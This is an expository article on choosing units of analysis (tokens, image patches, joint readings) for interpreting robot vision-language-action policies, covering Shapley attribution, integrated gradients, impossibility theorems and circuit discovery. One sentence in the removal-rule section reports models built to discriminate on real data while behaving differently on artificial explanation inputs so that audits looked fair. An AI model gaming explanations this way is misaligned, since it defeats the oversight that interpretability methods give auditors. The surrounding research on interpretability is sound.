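# Units of analysis for interpreting robot policies with pixel and joint-sensor inputs

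## What tokens provide when language models are interpreted

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Much recent work concerns language models, which are networks that continue a text, and researchers usually describe the input to these models in tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and a program splits the text into tokens before the network runs. Neural networks that control robots take in camera images and motor measurements, which have no such vocabulary. To explain a robot's behaviour in terms of its input, researchers must therefore first choose a unit of analysis, the piece of input
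 they will work with. They can then assign credit for the behaviour to individual units or trace connections between the units' positions.

### Robot policies and the tools for explaining them

An embodied policy is a trained network that turns sensor readings, and often an instruction, into movements of a robot or a simulated agent. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers build by taking a network already trained on images and text and training it further on robot demonstrations. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) defines the input at each moment as one or more camera images, an instruction, and a vector of readings from the robot's own body. The output is a single action or a short run of future actions.

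Those bodily readings are called proprioception and include joint angles, the position and orientation of the hand, and the opening of the gripper. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* that proprioception is the only input that shares the same continuous physical space as the actions, and that it has had none of the large-scale pretraining that vision and language have had.

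Images usually enter a VLA through a vision transformer, which divides the image into a grid of equal squares, called patches, and turns each patch into one vector. For example, a 224 by 224 pixel image divided into patches 14 pixels wide gives 256 patches. Engineers often call these vectors visual tokens, although they don't come from a vocabulary.

Attribution is one of three tools often used to explain such networks. It scores each unit of the input by how much it contributed to a particular output, for instance by measuring how fast the output changes as that unit changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, notes that these scores identify which inputs matter without showing how the network uses them.

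In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one chosen respect and saves the activations, the numbers the network computes along the way. The researcher then repeats one run with a chosen activation copied in from the other. If the output shifts toward the other run's output, the activation carried information on which the output depended. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) measures the effect as the score of the patched run minus the score of the same run without the patch. Each layer and position requires another pass through the network, so patching all of them in a large model takes a lot of computation.

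A circuit is a small part of a network's computation that is enough to produce a given behaviour. To find one, researchers draw the network as a graph. The nodes are components, such as the attention heads that move information between positions, and the edges show how information flows between them. Researchers then look for a small subgraph that reproduces the behaviour on inputs chosen to elicit it.

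### Five things a token supplies

A competent language model completes "When Anna and Paul left the office, Paul handed the keys to" with "Anna". If "Anna" replaces the second "Paul", the expected completion becomes "Paul". Researchers used sentences of this form to find one of the field's best-known circuits, which identifies the indirect object. Swapping the names relies on five properties of tokens, and each property provides a test for any other candidate unit.

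Tokens give researchers a fixed division of the text. A program called the tokenizer cuts up the text before the network runs, using a vocabulary that developers usually fix before training by merging character sequences that often occur together. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a vocabulary of about 32,000 items for the language model Llama-2-7b and about 128,000 for Llama-3-8b. Researchers who study the same model start from the same pieces and cannot shift a boundary to get a better result.

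Tokens recur across sentences. "Paul" is the same vocabulary item, with the same initial vector, in thousands of sentences, so an experimenter can collect those sentences and check whether a finding holds across them.

A person can look at a token and know roughly what it refers to. This also helps at the output end. With the logit lens, a researcher compares a vector from the middle of the network with the output vocabulary and lists the words it most resembles.

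A token can be replaced with another and leave the input valid. If "Anna" replaces "Paul" in a sentence, the sentence is still grammatical, has the same length (provided each name is one token), and resembles the text the model was trained on. A change in the output then comes from the name and not from damage to the input. Circuit discovery depends heavily on pairs of sentences like these.

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a separate vector for each token at every layer. A researcher comparing two runs can therefore copy the vector at one token, such as the second name in a prompt, from one run into the other without replacing the vectors at neighbouring tokens.

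A unit can pass some of these tests and fail others, and how much each failure matters depends on the tool. Attribution requires a division into units, and patching a single unit also requires a location in the network for that unit's activations. Recurrence matters most for claims about a policy in general rather than about one decision.

### One robot observation

At a single instant, the network controlling a robot arm with one camera might receive a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and a vector of eight more: seven joint angles and the gripper opening.

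The image is already divided into pixels, but the pixel grid depends on the camera and on how the engineers resized the picture, and it doesn't mark where a cup ends and the table begins. The joint vector has a more natural division because the robot's construction fixes its entries, but someone still has to choose a coordinate system. Zhao and colleagues ran part of their study with joint angles and most of it with the position and orientation of the hand. Their main format has 16 numbers per instant, eight of which belong to two quaternions. A quaternion represents an orientation with four numbers, none of which has a plain meaning by itself.

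The elbow entry appears in every observation, but a specific reading such as 0.4173 radians may never recur, and the exact image almost certainly will not. The inputs also differ in how much they mean on their own. An engineer can interpret an elbow angle directly, but can interpret a single pixel only as a shade of colour.

A robot policy also lacks the readable outputs that a language model has. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that the logit lens does not carry over, because robot actions belong to a control space and not to a vocabulary of words. A changed action is also hard to interpret by itself, because it may be noise and its significance appears only after many further steps.

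Replacing part of a robot policy's input is harder still. If the researcher changes only the elbow angle, it contradicts the image, which still shows the arm in its old posture. Covering the cup with a grey square produces an image that the camera would not have recorded. A simulator can restore consistency by rendering the scene again with the elbow moved, but this changes many pixels along with the joint angle.

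The designer decides whether each joint reading gets its own position in the sequence. Zhao and colleagues built five ways to feed the same readings into one VLA, π0.5. In one, they rounded each of the 16 numbers to one of 256 levels and wrote the result as text, which took roughly 66 tokens, or about four per number. Three others each turned all 16 numbers into a single vector with one position, so no reading had its own. The fifth kept the readings outside the main sequence and used them to rescale and shift activations throughout the part of the network that produces actions. *CogACT2* (2026) describes a VLA that uses two routes at once, with a single state token in the sequence and a separate signal from the same state into every layer of the action module. Patching only the state token would leave the second route unchanged.

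There is little sign that one way of giving a policy proprioception will prove best. On 45 simulated kitchen tasks, Zhao and colleagues measured a success rate of 54.6% without proprioception and between 55.7% and 57.7% with it, depending on the design. The 95% interval on the gain excluded zero only for the version that supplied proprioception as text. The ranking also changed with the task. The text version did best at moving objects, while a single vector placed after the image and language tokens did best at handling hinged and sliding parts.

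Researchers who patch VLAs have often focused on the instruction, the part of the input that consists of tokens. Wulff and Cangelosi gave two VLAs two camera views, a proprioceptive vector and an instruction at 10,000 recorded moments, and changed only the instruction. Both models reacted strongly when the researchers replaced "left" with "right" or removed the instruction, and comparatively little when they made the wording vaguer or named objects that were not in the scene.

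*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar design, in which the wording changed while the image, robot state and random noise stayed fixed. Copying features from the run with the original wording at the final block of a model called VLA-Adapter removed 96.8% of the difference in action. Copying them at the best single layer removed 31.3% in π0.5 and 10.5% in SmolVLA, a smaller model. These results are informative about words, but they leave open how the policy uses the position of the cup or the angle of the elbow.

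### Where tokens fall short

Tokens do not fully meet the standard either, because the tokenizer's fixed division need not split words into meaningful parts. Feucht and colleagues give the example of "northeastern", which the Llama-2 tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". "Hawaii" becomes two tokens with a capital letter and four without. Pieces like these recur and can be replaced, but they have no readable meaning related to the word.

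When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, language models largely recombine them. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) artificially split words that have their own token and examined the vector for the last piece. At layer 15 of Llama2-7B, the vocabulary item nearest to that vector was the original word in more than 80% of cases. For words with no single token, they inserted the last piece's vector into a prompt asking the model to repeat a word. The model produced the full word from at least one layer's vector in 77.4% of cases. It never did so for the rest, so either the model does not recombine every word or this technique does not detect every case.

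Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to study how a model joins the tokens of a split word. They split "poor" into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or". The model rebuilt "poor" well but "error" badly. They then copied one attention output, at the position of "or" in an early layer, from the "poor" run into the "error" run, which made the final representation resemble "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, copying this one output closed 53% of the gap between failed and successful rebuilding.

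When the pairs shared their first piece instead, as "folder" and "food" do, the same copy closed 1%. Copying the output of the feedforward block, which processes each position separately, closed 53%. So attention brings a signal from the earlier piece, and the feedforward block combines it with the piece already there. Busigin and Pinter found this pattern in all twelve models they tested, within the first 6 to 30% of the layers. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) adds that models tend to assemble the beginnings of a long word step by step before the whole word.

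An attribution that scores "po" and "or" separately therefore splits the score for what the network soon handles as one word. The effective unit can also be larger than a word. Feucht and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that try to recover a fact from a vector, to identify the tokens at and around each position. On the last token of multi-token words and of names such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in early layers, which did not happen on other tokens. The researchers interpret this drop as a sign that the model forms a single item from several tokens. They were much less successful at listing those items. Of the sequences they recovered from Wikipedia text, 44.9% were multi-token words or names for Llama-2-7b, and only 5% for Llama-3-8b.

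The vector at a token's position also contains information from other tokens. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to estimate how much of the vector at each position comes from the input token at that position. In BERT, an early language model with twelve layers, the median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) found that a probe could recover the previous token from a position's vector in a standard transformer until the last two layers.

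Researchers still dispute how damaging this is. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) reject the assumption that a deep layer's vector still corresponds to the token at its position. They found that the vector was substantially less similar to the original token vector by the middle layers, and that attention diagrams still looked linguistically plausible after they shuffled the tokens. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) likewise finds that deeper layers are poorly suited to interpretation in terms of input tokens. Brunner and colleagues, however, identified 93% of tokens from BERT's last layer by training a linear map back to the input space. These results are compatible because the network re-encodes the token, which makes direct comparison fail, but a trained map can still recover it from a vector that also contains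 much other information.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard left-to-right language models, two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last position, so that one vector in principle identifies the entire text. Later layers do not necessarily use all of that information, but a researcher who copies the vector at "Paul" may carry over more than a name, and increasingly so at deeper layers. The network's own parts are not an obvious substitute for tokens. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neurons, attention heads and layers are not natural units, since single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things and some representations seem to span layers.

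Still, researchers could measure most of these defects because tokens gave them a reference. Busigin and Pinter could score a model's failure to join "err" and "or" because "error" is also a single token with its own vector. They had to leave out every word that lacks such a vector, and a cup in a camera image has none either.

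## How an attribution depends on the units it is computed over

A researcher who reports an attribution score for the cup in a camera image has chosen to treat the cup as a unit. The score also depends on three other choices. The researcher chooses one number from the policy's output to explain, such as the gripper's closing speed. The researcher also chooses a rule for removing a unit, because the network needs a full image as input, and a baseline, which is the reference value that replaces whatever is removed.

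Together, these four choices determine a number $v(S)$ for every set $S$ of units. This number is the policy's output when the researcher removes every unit outside $S$. A formula then combines the numbers for all the sets into one score per unit.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 published methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain and how they summarise each feature's influence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a list of five choices and concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions. Both frameworks start from a given list of features. In a table of loan applicants, the columns are the features, but for a camera image someone has to choose them.

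### The formulas

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among the members. Suppose the units arrive one at a time in random order, starting from the baseline. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it arrives. For a set $N$ of $n$ units, unit $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

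where $|S|$ is the number of units in $S$, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly those units come before $i$. Game theorists have proved that this is the only formula with certain fairness properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that the proof settles little for neural networks, because researchers define $v(S)$ in several ways and get very different scores.

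The group version treats each group as a single unit. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, sort the units into non-overlapping groups $B_1,\dots,B_l$ and write $v_B(T)$ for the output when all members of the groups in $T$ are present. With $L=\{1,\dots,l\}$, group $k$ receives

$$\phi_{B_k}=\sum_{T\subseteq L\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|T|!\,(l-|T|-1)!}{l!}\,\bigl(v_B(T\cup\{k\})-v_B(T)\bigr)$$

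The Shapley value of a group of inputs treated as one unit generally differs from the sum of its members' separate Shapley values. It also stays the same when an engineer re-encodes the numbers inside the group without losing information, such as by changing the coordinates of a state vector.

Integrated gradients works differently. It moves the whole input gradually from the baseline $x'$ to its actual value $x$ and adds up the gradient of the output $f$ along the way:

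$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The method needs a network with usable gradients, but it does not have to run the network on every subset of units.

All three formulas satisfy completeness, which means the scores add up to the output on the real input minus the output on the baseline. If the baseline is a collection of inputs, the average output over the collection is subtracted instead. Game theorists call this property efficiency.

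### A ball and a paddle

Suppose a policy presses a button (output 1) when at least one of three pixels is visible and does nothing (output 0) otherwise. Two of the pixels show a ball and one shows a paddle. All three are visible in the input and hidden in the baseline, so the total credit to divide is 1.

When the units are pixels, the first pixel added changes the output from 0 to 1 and the other two change nothing, whatever the order. Each pixel comes first in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The ball's two pixels therefore get 2/3 in total, and the paddle's one pixel gets 1/3.

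When the units are objects, there are only two orders, and each object comes first in one of them. The group formula gives the ball ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/2, and the paddle also gets 1/2.

A simpler method removes one pixel at a time from the full image and records how much the output falls. Two pixels always remain visible, so the output stays at 1 and every pixel scores 0. The scores add up to 0 instead of 1, so the method is not complete.

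These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. The ball's 2/3 is the probability that a ball pixel appears first when pixels appear in random order. This depends on area, so if the ball filled nine pixels and the paddle one, the ball would get 9/10 even though the policy followed the same rule. The 1/2 is the probability that the ball appears before the paddle when whole objects appear in random order, and the two objects score equally because either is enough by itself. The 0 means that the policy would still press the button if one pixel failed, but the pixels do matter, since hiding all three changes the output.

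Integrated gradients depends on how the policy responds to partly visible pixels, which the description of this policy leaves out. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the visibility of the ball pixels and $q$ that of the paddle pixel, each between 0 and 1. If the output is $p_1+p_2+q$, capped at 1, each pixel gets 1/3. If it is $p_1+p_2+4q$, capped at 1, the paddle pixel gets 2/3 and the two ball pixels share the remaining 1/3. The two policies behave identically whenever each pixel is either fully visible or fully hidden.

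### Splitting and merging units

The ball's Shapley value fell from 2/3 to 1/2 when its two pixels merged into one unit. *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks* (van den Brink, 2012) proves that no method of dividing credit has all three of these properties: the scores add up to the total, a unit that never changes the output gets zero, and two units that merge keep their combined score. The Shapley value has the first two, and under any other formula that has them, merging units can also change their combined score.

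The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that weights every set of other units equally, lacks the first property. In the example, each pixel gets 1/4, and the ball gets 1/2 whether its pixels are separate or merged. But merging the ball's pixels doubles the paddle's score from 1/4 to 1/2, although the paddle has not changed.

Integrated gradients has all three properties. The theorem does not apply to it because it also uses half-visible inputs, which do not appear in $v(S)$. This is also why its attributions depend on half-visible pixels, as described above. Van den Brink also found that the conflict disappears if units can cooperate only along a network of connections without loops, but a grid of neighbouring pixels has many loops.

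The number of units also affects comparisons between kinds of input. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, computed Shapley values for whole video frames and single words in six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. One of the models, VideoLLaMA3, received up to 180 frames. Video contributed strongly to its answers when the researchers summed the absolute Shapley values, but the average frame contributed much less than the average word. A similar comparison between a robot's camera and joint-sensor inputs would depend on how many units the researcher divided each input into.

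Scores can change even if the list of units stays the same and only the precision of a value changes. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) applied SHAP, a popular set of methods for estimating Shapley values, to a classifier that predicts whether a person has a high income. They replaced exact ages with twelve ranges without changing the classifier. For one person, age dropped from the most important feature to the fifth, and in some other cases its rank changed by as many as 20 places.

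In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) ran a more controlled test on 120 people and found a milder effect. Grouping ages into three to ten ranges changed the SHAP score for age by more than the method's random variation in all six versions tested, but the feature ranking barely changed. Patel also showed that grouping the ages is mathematically the same as explaining the original model on rounded inputs, so part of the shift comes from giving the model different data. Developers also round joint readings when they turn them into text, though the 256 levels in the π0.5 experiment are much finer than Patel's groupings of at most ten ranges.

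### Scores for single features

Pixel scores have trouble with the ball and paddle because the output depends on the pixels jointly. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, proved that for some joint functions no set of scores for single features can be free of error. They studied self-attributing networks, which build the attribution into the prediction. In the simplest kind, the network computes one contribution $\alpha_i$ from each feature and its prediction is their sum. The insertion error measures how badly these contributions describe a target function $f^*$ when only the features in $S$ are switched on:

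$$\Bigl|\,f^*(x_S)-f^*(0)-\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\,\Bigr|$$

The researchers then add up this error over every possible set $S$.

The main theorem in You et al. applies to a narrow family of functions. Each of $d$ features is either 0 or 1, and the features fall into three blocks of equal size. The target is the product of all features in the first two blocks plus the product of all features in the last two. When every feature is 1, the total insertion error of any network with one contribution per feature is at least a value found by solving an optimisation problem. A companion theorem covers errors from deleting features when the target is the product of all of them. The paper calls such features correlated, but in the theorems this means only that the target multiplies them together. The theorems do not address whether features tend to vary together in the data, as an elbow angle and the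 picture of the elbow do.

The researchers computed the bound for 2 to 20 features and fitted exponential curves to the results. They conjectured, but did not prove, that the bound follows this trend as the number of features grows. On those curves, each extra feature multiplies the total deletion error by about 1.9 and the growing part of the total insertion error by about 1.2.

The average error per set falls as features are added, because the number of sets doubles with each feature. With 18 features, giving every feature a score of zero produces a total insertion error of only 128 across 262,144 sets. The theorems therefore show that single-feature scores cannot be exact for these functions, but they give much less information about how far off the scores usually are.

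They also do not limit how well a typical VLA can perform, since it does not predict by adding up separate pixel contributions. They matter when a researcher computes pixel scores for such a network and adds them to predict the effect of removing several pixels. In the ball-and-paddle example, Shapley values of 1/3 imply that one visible pixel produces an output of 1/3, but it produces 1. Scores of 1/2 for each pixel minimize the total error, which is still 2 over the seven non-empty sets of pixels.

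Scoring groups of features removes the error. You et al. proved that when a polynomial multiplies features together in $m$ different groups, $m$ group scores are enough to describe every insertion and deletion exactly. The groups may overlap, and they need not be objects. An exact description of the ball-and-paddle policy gives +1 to each pixel, −1 to each pair of pixels and +1 to all three together. This description uses seven scores for three pixels, including −1 for the pair that makes up the ball.

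### Removing a unit

The imaginary policy had a defined response to hidden pixels, but a real policy has usually trained only on complete observations, so a researcher who removes a unit has to put something in its place. A common choice is a fixed baseline such as zeros, the average value or a blurred image. None of these is neutral for a robot. A joint angle of zero is a real posture, for example, and a camera records a black image in the dark. Researchers can also draw replacement values at random from other recordings, or use conditional replacement, which draws only values that are plausible given the units still present. Sarpong and Commey note that random and conditional replacement agree only if the features are statistically independent, which a robot's readings are not.

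Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe the choice as a catch-22. Replacing one of several related units on its own creates inputs that the model was never trained on. Their example is a model trained on two numbers and their product. If a researcher replaces the product with a random value, it no longer matches the other two numbers, and the output depends on how the model extrapolates. An elbow reading that contradicts the camera image is another such input. Kumar and colleagues also cite researchers who exploited this problem by building models that discriminated illegally on real data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs, so that their explanations looked fair.

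Conditional replacement avoids impossible inputs but can give credit to units that the model does not use. Suppose a new policy's output depends only on the paddle pixel, and is 1 when that pixel is visible and 0 otherwise. The ball and paddle always appear together, in half of all scenes. With hidden pixels as the baseline, the paddle gets all the credit. With conditional replacement, the expected output starts at 1/2 and rises to 1 once any one of the three pixels is known to be visible. A ball pixel is the first to be revealed in two thirds of the possible orders, so the ball gets 1/3 and the paddle gets 1/6.

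Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing in a linear model that predicts diabetes progression. The model did not use seven of its ten features, yet conditional replacement gave those seven non-zero scores, while a fixed baseline gave them scores of zero.

Sundararajan and Najmi also identified a problem that is especially serious for continuous readings. An exact elbow angle of 0.4173 radians, for example, is likely to occur only once in the recorded data. If every input value is unique in this way and a researcher estimates the conditional averages directly from the data, knowing any one value identifies a single recording. The first unit added then gets all the credit, so averaging over the possible orders gives every unit the same score whatever the model does. Treating nearby values as equal helps, but the scores then depend on how near counts as equal, and Sundararajan and Najmi found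 no clear way to decide.

Some researchers still prefer conditional replacement. Covert and colleagues argue that it is the only removal rule consistent with the axioms of probability. A feature that the model does not read may also deserve credit if it stands in for one that the model does read, as a postcode can stand in for race. Researchers disagree partly because they want to know different things. To find out which sensor's failure would affect the policy's behaviour, a researcher needs a rule that assigns zero to sensors the policy does not read. Conditional replacement is better suited to finding which facts about a scene predict the policy's behaviour, provided that someone can model how the parts of the scene depend on one another.

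### Impossibility results

Even with all four choices settled, a score may not support the conclusions people draw from it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

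One theorem concerns a person who uses a feature's score to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the current input, for example that the output rises or falls with the feature. According to the theorem, no test based only on the attribution can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

In a model with one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at the current input minus the average output over the baseline. Neither output depends on the slope at the current input, so a function that is rising there and one that is falling there can have the same score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general case by constructing a model that has any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen score.

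The theorem requires a baseline that lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question and a class of models flexible enough to change slope sharply, which neural networks usually are. It is a worst-case result, so attributions for a particular trained network might be more reliable. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several datasets and computed attributions for 20 examples per network. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Plain gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images, with single pixels as features, every method was comparable to guessing.

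One recommended approach is to choose a specific question and run the model many times to answer it. For a robot policy, that could mean rendering the same scene with a ball in twenty different positions and recording the policy's action each time.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a different limit, which applies to ranking features by overall importance when some are strongly correlated. They checked the proof by computer. No ranking can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same when developers retrain the model from a different random start, and place every pair of features in order. This is because equally good models can rely on different members of a correlated pair. They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68%.

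This instability could arise in a robot policy with two cameras that both show the cup. One training run might produce a policy that relies heavily on the left camera, and the next might produce one that relies heavily on the right. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores over 25 or more trained models and reporting a tie where the features are interchangeable. Training that many models takes little compute for the decision trees in most of their tests, but a great deal for a VLA.

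### Grouping as a remedy

A tie between two cameras amounts to treating them as a group, and several researchers recommend giving credit to groups from the start. In *Shapley Sets*, Sivill and Flach (2023) use the function $x_1+2x_2x_3$, with every feature equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. All three Shapley values are 1, although setting $x_2$ or $x_3$ to zero lowers the output by 2, and setting $x_1$ to zero lowers it by only 1. Their method merges features that interact. Features interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. In this example, the method gives 1 to $x_1$ and 2 to the pair of $x_2$ and $x_3$.

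Grouping units solves some of the problems above. It can describe joint functions exactly, and it removes the need to divide credit between two redundant cameras. If a group contains all the units that must agree with one another, replacing the whole group also avoids contradictions inside it. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies to grouped units, because they extend it to arbitrary groups of features.

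The main objection is that someone has to choose the groups. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with features A, B and C, where C is an exact copy of B. If only A and B are units, A's Shapley value under conditional replacement is half its effect alone plus half its effect once B is known. If C is also a unit, the weights become one third and two thirds. A's importance relative to B changes, even though the model behaves the same way on every real input. An auditor who wanted a particular answer could therefore get closer to it by choosing the units.

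Automatic grouping still involves a choice of units, but the choice is less visible. The groups that Sivill and Flach obtain depend on the removal rule and on how large an interaction must be to count. For the original ball-and-paddle policy, their method would merge all three pixels, because each makes the others redundant, and would give the group a score of 1. That result is accurate but useless to someone asking about the ball. You et al. train a network to propose groups, but they set each group's size to 20% of the features and the maximum number of groups to 20 in advance.

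Pollard and Wray say they chose frames and words as units because these are the smallest pieces that mean something to a person. Objects are an obvious counterpart in a robot's camera image, though a gripper holding a cup could reasonably count as one unit or two.

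## What circuit discovery requires of the input

Attribution requires a list of units and a rule for removing them. Circuit discovery requires more because a circuit describes how information moves through the network, and researchers usually want that description to hold for many inputs. The standard procedure requires a counterfactual input (a second valid input that differs from the first in one chosen respect) and input positions that play the same role in every example. Text often meets both conditions, but camera images and joint readings rarely do.

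### Finding a circuit

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a language model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". A competent model puts most of the probability on endings above 41. In the counterfactual sentence, the war starts in 1701, so almost any ending is valid.

The researcher first chooses a number $M$ that measures the behaviour. Here it is the probability of valid endings minus the probability of invalid ones. As in any activation patching, the researcher then saves the activations from both sentences. For each edge $e$ in the graph of the network, the researcher runs the original sentence $x$ again, but gives the component at the end of the edge the value that the edge carried for the counterfactual sentence $x'$. The effect of the edge is the change in $M$:

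$$\mathrm{IE}(e)=M(x\mid e=e_{x'})-M(x)$$

An edge that carries the starting year has a large effect, but one that carries the same value in both sentences has none, even if the model needs it to do the task. This pair of sentences therefore cannot reveal, for example, any components that recognise that the sentence is about dates. The choice of counterfactual determines which part of the model's behaviour the circuit explains.

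The researcher next builds a small graph from the edges with the strongest effects, disables all other edges, and checks how much of $M$ remains.

Attribution patching is a cheaper method that estimates all the effects from one run on each sentence and one backward pass, which computes gradients. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{IE}(e)\approx(z_u^{*}-z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v M(x)$$

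where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original sentence, $z_u^{*}$ is its output on the counterfactual, and $\nabla_v M(x)$ is the rate at which $M$ changes with the input to $v$. Suppose that the output of $u$ is a single number, which rises from 2 to 5, and that $M$ falls by 0.1 for each unit of increase. The estimated effect is then −0.3. This is correct if $M$ keeps falling at the same rate all the way from 2 to 5. If $M$ levels off or starts to rise, the estimate is wrong, and the researcher will find out only by doing the real patch.

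### Positions with the same role

A transformer applies the same components at every position, so each edge occurs once for each token. Automatic methods have commonly summed an edge's scores over all positions. Haklay and colleagues identify two errors that this summing causes.

One error is cancellation. If an edge scores +6 at one token and −5 at another, its total is 1, and it ranks below an edge that scores +1 at each of two tokens. This affected edge rankings for GPT2-small, an early language model, on the task of identifying the indirect object. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between a ranking by absolute scores, which cannot cancel, and a ranking by signed scores summed over positions. Rankings made with the same method on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%. For the top 10% of edges, the figures were 12.1% and 2.3%.

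The other error is that a sum favours edges with small effects at many positions over edges with a large effect at one. In a similar comparison, the top 1% of edges differed by 17.5% between summing absolute scores and taking the largest, against 3.6% for the control.

Haklay and colleagues therefore score each edge separately at each position. They also score the edges through which an attention head at one token reads from another. For these, they calculate exactly how the patch changes the head's output and use the gradient only to estimate that output's effect on $M$. On the task about the war, the resulting circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than circuits that don't distinguish positions, and were equally faithful.

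This works directly only if all the sentences have the same structure. In real text, the fifth token might be a subject in one sentence and a verb in the next. The researchers solve this with a schema, a set of labels that divides every example into spans with the same roles. "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both receive the label "Subject", although they differ in length. Each edge $e$ of the circuit then connects two spans, and its score is

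$$\mathrm{score}(e)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{a\in A_i(e)}s_i(a)$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $A_i(e)$ is the set of token-level edges in example $i$ that run between the two spans, and $s_i(a)$ is the score of edge $a$. The formula sums the scores within each example, then averages across examples. To test the circuit on a particular sentence, the researchers convert each span-level edge back into all its token-level edges. They also had language models write and apply the schemas, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human-written schemas.

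The formula still adds signed scores, so effects can cancel within a span or between examples. The risk of cancellation within a span is small when the span contains two or three tokens, but larger for an object in an image, which can cover dozens of patches.

### What could replace a span

In a camera image, the patch in row five and column nine might show a cup in one scene and bare table in the next. A schema for images would therefore need labels such as "object to grasp", "gripper" and "destination", and a way to assign patches to them. This is fairly easy in a simulator, because the program records which object produced each pixel. With a real camera, a person or another network has to outline the objects.

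The schema formula would work with such labels, but two of its assumptions would be hard to meet. Haklay and colleagues assume that each span is a run of consecutive tokens and that the spans come in the same order in every example. A network usually receives patches row by row, so a cup four patches tall appears as four separate runs with pieces of table between them. Objects also have no fixed order, and one may hide another completely.

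The sum also grows with the number of patches the object covers. If a cup covers 12 patches and the gripper covers 10, the edge between them combines 120 patch-level edges. If the cup moves closer to the camera and covers 30 patches, the same edge combines 300. Apparent size can therefore affect the ranking, much as the ball's area affected its Shapley value. Dividing by the number of patch-level edges would remove this effect but also lower the score of a cup that the policy recognises from its handle alone.

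Joint readings are easier to align in one way, because the elbow entry means the same thing in every observation. But an edge needs a position at each end, and the elbow reading has no position of its own in policies that combine all the readings into one vector.

Recordings are also hard to align in time. Reaching for a cup might take 40 steps in one recording and 70 in another, so at step 50 the robot would have finished reaching in only the first. The natural equivalent of a span would be a phase of the movement, such as reaching, grasping or carrying, with one boundary where the gripper closes.

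Researchers can avoid schemas by treating a very large group of positions, such as all the image positions, as one unit. Such a group has the same role in every example, but the resulting circuit cannot separate the cup's positions from the table's.

### Substitute images

The sentences about the war differ in one number, and both are ordinary English. Researchers have tried several ways to make a comparable pair of images.

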